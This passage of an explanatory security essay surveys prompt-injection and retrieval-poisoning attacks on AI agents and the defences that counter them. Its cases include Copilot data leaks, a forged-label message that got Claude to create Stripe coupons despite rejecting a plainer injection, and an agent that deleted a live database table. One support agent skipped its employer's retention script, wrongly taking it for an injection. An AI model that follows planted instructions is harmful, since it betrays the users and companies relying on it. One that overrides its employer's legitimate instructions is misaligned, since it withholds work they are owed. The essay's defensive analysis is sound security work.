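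- Saved files: Copilot saved a document containing a link with the data in it. Microsoft's own background software later followed the link.
- Code: Copilot ran a program that sent the data straight to an outside server.

The saved-file leak is the hardest to notice. Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026) reports that the requests arrived one to eight minutes after the chat ended, even if nobody opened the file. A company that monitored only Copilot's replies and the employee's browser would have missed these requests.

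Copilot runs code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that, according to Microsoft's documentation, blocks outgoing traffic, so the code leak should have been impossible. Microsoft rated this flaw critical.

According to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026), Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft closed the code leak on 17 September, the saved-file leak on 11 November and the image leak on 15 November. It made the changes on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. Cato knew of no real attacks.

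### Which failures a stricter design removes

These failures fall into three kinds, and one attack can combine several of them.

| Kind of failure | Examples | Stricter design |
|---|---|---|
| An exit that nobody listed | Rovo's page-opening tool, ReLeak's saved files | Block every connection by default, and treat writing a link to a file as sending data |
| A trusted destination that outsiders can use | Cowork's uploads, Teams in EchoLeak, Bing in SearchLeak and ReLeak, the expired domain in ForcedLeak | Check the full address or the receiving account, not just the domain |
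| A faulty parser, or another bug in the check itself | EchoLeak's link filter, SalesBleed's URL filter, SearchLeak's late conversion, ReLeak's sandbox | Show agents' replies as plain text, and enforce the rule when a connection is made |

Blocking connections by default works well when they come from the agent's own machine. If Rovo's page-opening tool had been able to reach only a short list of sites, it wouldn't have mattered that the search setting didn't cover that tool. But in the saved-file leak, Microsoft's background software made the request, so a rule on Copilot's machine wouldn't have stopped it. The company has to know which other programs will process what the agent writes, and it can easily miss one in a product it didn't build.

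OpenAI's rule for exact addresses would have stopped the requests that went through Teams and Bing. It wouldn't have helped with Cowork, because an upload can go to an ordinary address with the stolen files in the body of the request. For uploads and emails, the check must establish who can read the data at the destination.

A filter can miss a forbidden link in the agent's reply because the browser interprets the same text differently. Writing a better filter fixes the known mismatch, but attackers can look for another. If the support desk shows replies as plain text, neither program has to look for links. The desk's own software can still add a link to the customer's account, built from the account number.

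The other way to avoid a mismatch is to check the connection itself. Microsoft's browser policy did this in EchoLeak, so the attack needed a trusted Teams address as well as a way past the link filter. Such a check can also have bugs, as ReLeak's sandbox did, so the company has to test it by trying to send something out.

Blocking live images in replies would have stopped EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the image part of ReLeak. A support desk would lose very little by doing this, since its agent rarely needs to show pictures from other websites. Vendors have a harder choice because their customers want rich replies, saved files and working code, and ReLeak got data out through each of these features.

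### Comparing the two records

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested both defences against the same adaptive attacker. A chatbot's standing instructions contained three secrets, and another model tried to extract them, with ten attacks per round. Input sanitisation, which combined pattern rules with a language model that looked for injections, failed at round 39. An output filter that blocked any reply containing text from the instructions held for 500 rounds in each of three runs.

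The test's design made this apparently decisive win for output validation nearly certain. Deep and colleagues counted a leak only if the secret appeared word for word, and the filter blocked exactly those replies. They acknowledge that if the chatbot had encoded the secret or spelled it out letter by letter, the filter would have let it through and the scoring would have missed it. They also tested only direct injection. Several of them work for Swept AI, which sells tools for verifying such defences.

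The experiment shows why a filter on outgoing replies can be easier to get right than a sanitiser. The filter compares replies with a short list of known secrets, while the sanitiser has to catch every way of asking for them. This advantage is smaller for customer records, because the company can't list everything that would be harmful to reveal.

Exit checks and detectors differ more clearly after a failure. An exit failure is an ordinary bug. Someone can identify which request got out and why, the vendor can fix it, and anyone can repeat the test. Microsoft took between four and 16 weeks to fix each ReLeak flaw. When a detector misses a text, its developers can add that text to the training data, but nobody knows how many other wordings would still get through.

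Yet similar bugs keep appearing. Bing served as a relay in the attack on ChatGPT's link check, then in SearchLeak and ReLeak. Copilot leaked data through image addresses in 2025 and twice more in 2026. Microsoft evidently fixed one path without closing off the whole class of bugs. Cato also used AI agents to search for the ReLeak flaws, so automated attackers can now probe outbound paths as persistently as Nasr and colleagues probed detectors.

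A flaw in an output check can also be easier to reuse than an injection. An injection that works on one model often fails on another, but every customer of a hosted product runs the same URL filter. An attacker who finds a way past the filter on a trial account can expect it to work against every customer until the vendor fixes it, though each victim's agent still has to follow an injection first.

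This list does not show that exit checks fail more often than detectors. Data can't leak without an exit, so every published theft involves an open exit or a failed check. When a check blocks a request, there is usually no leak to write about, and the attempt goes into a log that outsiders never see. Security companies also have much more reason to publish successful attacks than failed ones.

The same bias affects detectors. EchoLeak and all three ReLeak attacks got past Microsoft's injection classifier, so both defences failed each time. But any email that the classifier caught would never have reached the exit check or become a published case. To compare failure rates, researchers would need vendors' logs of blocked attempts at both points, and they would need to test exit checks with attacks as strong as those they have used on detectors.

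## Harm that never leaves the system

Even if the support desk's agent can't send anything to outsiders, the stranger's ticket can still make it tell an employee the wrong refund policy, approve a refund, change an account, or post a misleading message to colleagues, as in SalesBleed. Egress validation doesn't prevent any of this. OpenAI acknowledges this limit for ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which blocks live web requests. In a passage Willison quotes, the company warns that an injection in a stored page or an uploaded file could still affect how ChatGPT responds and whether its response is accurate.

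Bad internal advice can cause a security incident even without an attacker. Evoke Security's *AI Security Risks* describes a case at Meta in which an engineer followed an agent's wrong advice, thinking a colleague had written it. For two hours, employees without the right permissions could have opened company and user data, though Meta said none did. An attacker who controls what an agent reads could try to cause the same kind of mistake deliberately.

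### False answers from planted documents

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) showed in *PoisonedRAG* that an attacker can control an answer with only a few documents. They chose 100 factual questions and a wrong answer to each, then added five texts per question to a collection of about 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. Each text began with a copy of the question, so the system would retrieve it, and then presented the wrong answer as fact, without giving any instructions. The system, which ran on Google's PaLM 2, gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time. Against an agent that ran its own searches, the attack succeeded 72% of the time on this collection, and 58% and 52% on two others.

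The setup favoured the attacker because the system retrieved five passages per question. The five planted texts usually filled all five places, so the model saw nothing that contradicted them. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) repeated the attack on GPT-4o-mini, and it succeeded 62% of the time. When they added more texts with the correct answer, the rate fell to 11%, and it fell to 3% when they added even more. Detectors that look for unnatural text made almost no difference. TrustRAG, a defence that combines filtering with other safeguards, reduced the rate from 62% to 5%. But the benchmark used existing attacks, so it doesn't show how well TrustRAG would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

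Attackers have also become more economical. CorruptRAG, from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), needs only one text per question. The text gives the wrong answer and dismisses sources with the right one as outdated. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, tested it on GPT-5-mini with 921 questions and compared it with an ordinary false passage. The table covers only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack and for which it retrieved the planted text:

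| System | Fooled by an ordinary false passage | Fooled by CorruptRAG | Typical time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG, one search | 49.3% | 81.9% | 6 seconds |
| Agent that can search repeatedly | 14.9% | 43.8% | 11 seconds |
| Model that writes code to compare about 2,600 passages | 16.1% | 24.4% | 80 seconds |

Letting the agent search again helps a lot, probably because it finds other passages that contradict the false one. But when CorruptRAG fooled the agent, 63% of the wrong answers repeated the attack's language about outdated sources, compared with 34% for plain RAG. An employee who reads that the correct policy is outdated may find the false answer more convincing.

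GPT-5-mini is a small, older model, and a stronger one might do better. But Korn's questions were about public facts, which a model may have learned in training. It has no such knowledge of a company's refund policy, so it has less basis for rejecting a false one. *DenialRAG* (2026) tested eight models and found no attack or defence that was strongest everywhere, so a company would have to test its own system.

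Agents may trust a database even more than a document. In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) planted false entries in a database that describes a company's code. In one case, they invented a function that cleans user input, and the agent concluded that a security hole appeared to be closed. Nine models accepted false security claims in all 269 valid trials when the question pointed at the planted entry, but in only 3% to 55% of trials when the question was open-ended. GPT-5.1 always rejected the false data when it was pasted into the prompt but always accepted it when it came from a tool.

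This attack requires permission to edit the database. Someone filling in a contact form lacks that permission but could hijack an agent that has a record-editing tool. One injection could then alter a customer's record, and other agents would later treat the altered record as fact, even after staff had deleted the original ticket.

### Untrusted content plus a sensitive action

Data theft requires all three parts of the lethal trifecta, but a harmful action requires only two conditions. In the talk described in *Breaking the Lethal Trifecta (Without Ruining Your Agents)*, Bullen used the term "lethal bifecta" for the combination of untrusted content and the ability to take a sensitive action. The attacker doesn't need to read anything private or receive anything back. *Lethal Bifecta*, a page of notes, points out that egress controls won't catch a destructive change to the company's own database,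 while a review of sensitive actions won't catch a quiet web request to an attacker. A company therefore needs both controls.

*Claude Metadata-Spoofing Attack* describes a demonstration in which a hostile text message led Claude to create discount coupons in a Stripe account. Claude had rejected a straightforward injection, but the successful message imitated the labels that the messaging tool used to show who had sent each text. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI agent closes ticket, drops a production table* covers a security vendor's demonstration in which an agent asked to close a ticket deleted a live database table.

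An internal change can also leak data. Willison describes an attack on an agent connected to Supabase, a database service. A support ticket contained instructions for the agent to copy secret access tokens into a new message on the same ticket, where the customer could read them. The agent only had to write to the company's own database, so read-only access would have prevented the leak.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published in October 2025, combines theft and harmful actions in one rule. Within a session, an agent that works without supervision may have at most two of these properties:

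- It processes untrusted inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" means altering something such as a record or an account. An agent that reads tickets and approves refunds has all three properties even if it can't contact anyone outside, because the refund system is sensitive. Under Meta's rule, the agent needs a person's approval or another reliable check.

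Bullen's test is stricter than Meta's about broad communication, which it counts as a sensitive action. Suppose an agent reads public bug reports and posts summaries to all staff, but can't open private data or sensitive systems. Meta's test allows it to run unsupervised because it has only two of the properties Meta lists, but under Bullen's a person would have to review the posts.

Meta's rule also counts properties per session, which is a weakness against stored injections. An agent might read a ticket in one session and save a note about it, then read the note in another session where it can approve refunds. If the company no longer treats the note as untrusted, neither session breaks the rule. Meta says the rule isn't enough to prevent misinformation in an agent's answers. An agent that reads tickets and customer accounts but can't change anything satisfies the rule but can still give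 an employee a false refund policy.

### Validating actions inside the company

The payment system accepts the support agent's calls because the agent is logged in. But as OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out, a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorised. A company can address this by having output validation check internal actions as well as outgoing data.

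If the refund tool accepts only an order number, an amount and a reason from a list, an injection can't pass free text to the next system, but it can still supply a wrong amount in the correct format.

In a transcript from *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a support agent authorised to refund up to $500 passed an $899 request to the billing team. But the same agent skipped its employer's customer-retention script because it mistook the script for a prompt injection. An agent could dismiss a refund limit the same way, so the refund tool has to enforce the limit itself.

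The same applies to recipients. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), a malicious customer tried to get a refund sent to a payment method other than the one used for the purchase. Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions included a policy against this, but it failed to follow the policy. A program that looked up the order before allowing a refund blocked the attempt. Neither kind of limit catches a small refund to the original card when the customer isn't owed one.

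To catch that, the tool has to check whether the refund is due. *trajectory-judge* (2026) lists what a refund agent must do, including verifying the customer, looking up the order, reading the policy for that item and refunding exactly the amount the eligibility check authorised. Ordinary software can enforce most of these steps, but the result is still wrong if someone has altered the order record or the policy.

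Bullen suggests carrying out reversible actions immediately, which works well for a changed address as long as someone notices the mistake. A company can hold a refund for a day before paying it, but it can't undo what an employee has already told a customer.

A person who approves an agent's actions may see only what the agent took from the ticket. In one task from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a customer's comment falsely claims that a staff member has agreed to a full refund, and a user asks the agent for a short status update. If the agent reports the claim as fact, the approver has no obvious reason to refuse the refund. The approval screen should show who made the claim, next to the payment record.

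Agents can check a claim against several independent sources. When Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues let agents compare the database with other tools, their acceptance rate for false claims fell from 100% to between 0% and 25%. Warnings in the agents' instructions had no effect. Agreement between sources is only useful if they are independent. In PoisonedRAG, all five retrieved passages agreed because the attacker had written all of them. The company therefore has to know who wrote each source, and on some topics it may have only one, such as a single refund manual.

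### A $400 refund

Suppose a customer paid $400 for a year's subscription, used it for ten months and isn't entitled to a refund. The customer's ticket contains an instruction for any AI that reads it to approve a full refund, and the agent follows it. The company might have any of these checks:

| Check | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Network filter | Allows the refund, because the agent contacts only the company's payment system | Doesn't consider whether the refund is due |
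| $500 refund limit | Allows the refund | A limit below $400 would also delay genuine refunds |
| Source label | Stops the refund, because the agent chose it after reading untrusted text | Also stops genuine refunds that customers request by ticket |
| Sanitiser | Prevents the refund if it removes the instruction before the agent reads it | Misses a false claim that staff have already agreed |

The refund limit still reduces the damage, but if 25 customers each submit such a ticket, the company loses $10,000 without any refund exceeding $500. A daily cap of $2,000 would let through only five of these refunds a day, though genuine refunds would count towards the same cap. If the tool also sends money only to the card that paid, and never more than the original payment, a stranger with no paid account gets nothing.

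The source label is the only one of the four that reliably stops this refund, but it can't distinguish this customer from one who really was charged twice, so it works best as a trigger for another check. When a refund request comes from a ticket, a program could look for two payments on the same invoice. If it finds them, it can approve the refund without relying on the customer's account. If the customer claims that staff agreed to the refund, the program could look for a note in a field that only staff can edit. An employee would handle the remaining cases.

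### What sanitisation and source checks add

For actions such as refunds, output validation still scales better than sanitisation because the company writes rules for each tool, not each ticket. Sanitisation adds protection where the company has overlooked an action, such as changing a delivery address, or misjudged how sensitive an action is.

No comparable rule exists for answers. A program can check that a refund is below $500, but it needs a reliable copy of the refund policy to check whether the agent described the policy correctly. If that copy is wrong, the check can approve a wrong answer.

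Sanitisation helps less with false answers because the planted text may contain no instruction to remove. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with a reranker, a second model that reads each retrieved passage alongside the question and keeps the most relevant ones. The reranker cut the success rate of planted instructions from 67.2% to 2.4%, but that of ordinary false passages only from 37.0% to 27.6%. The success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack fell from 72.6% to 34.8%. The researchers then built a stronger attack to get past rerankers. They used a small model, Llama 3 8B, so the exact rates may not carry over to current systems.

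Source checks are more useful here, because an agent that searches only the approved manual never reads a customer's false statement about refunds. When the agent has to use a ticket, for example to explain how colleagues fixed an obscure fault, it can tell the employee which parts come from a customer and which from staff, though the employee may still believe a false claim.
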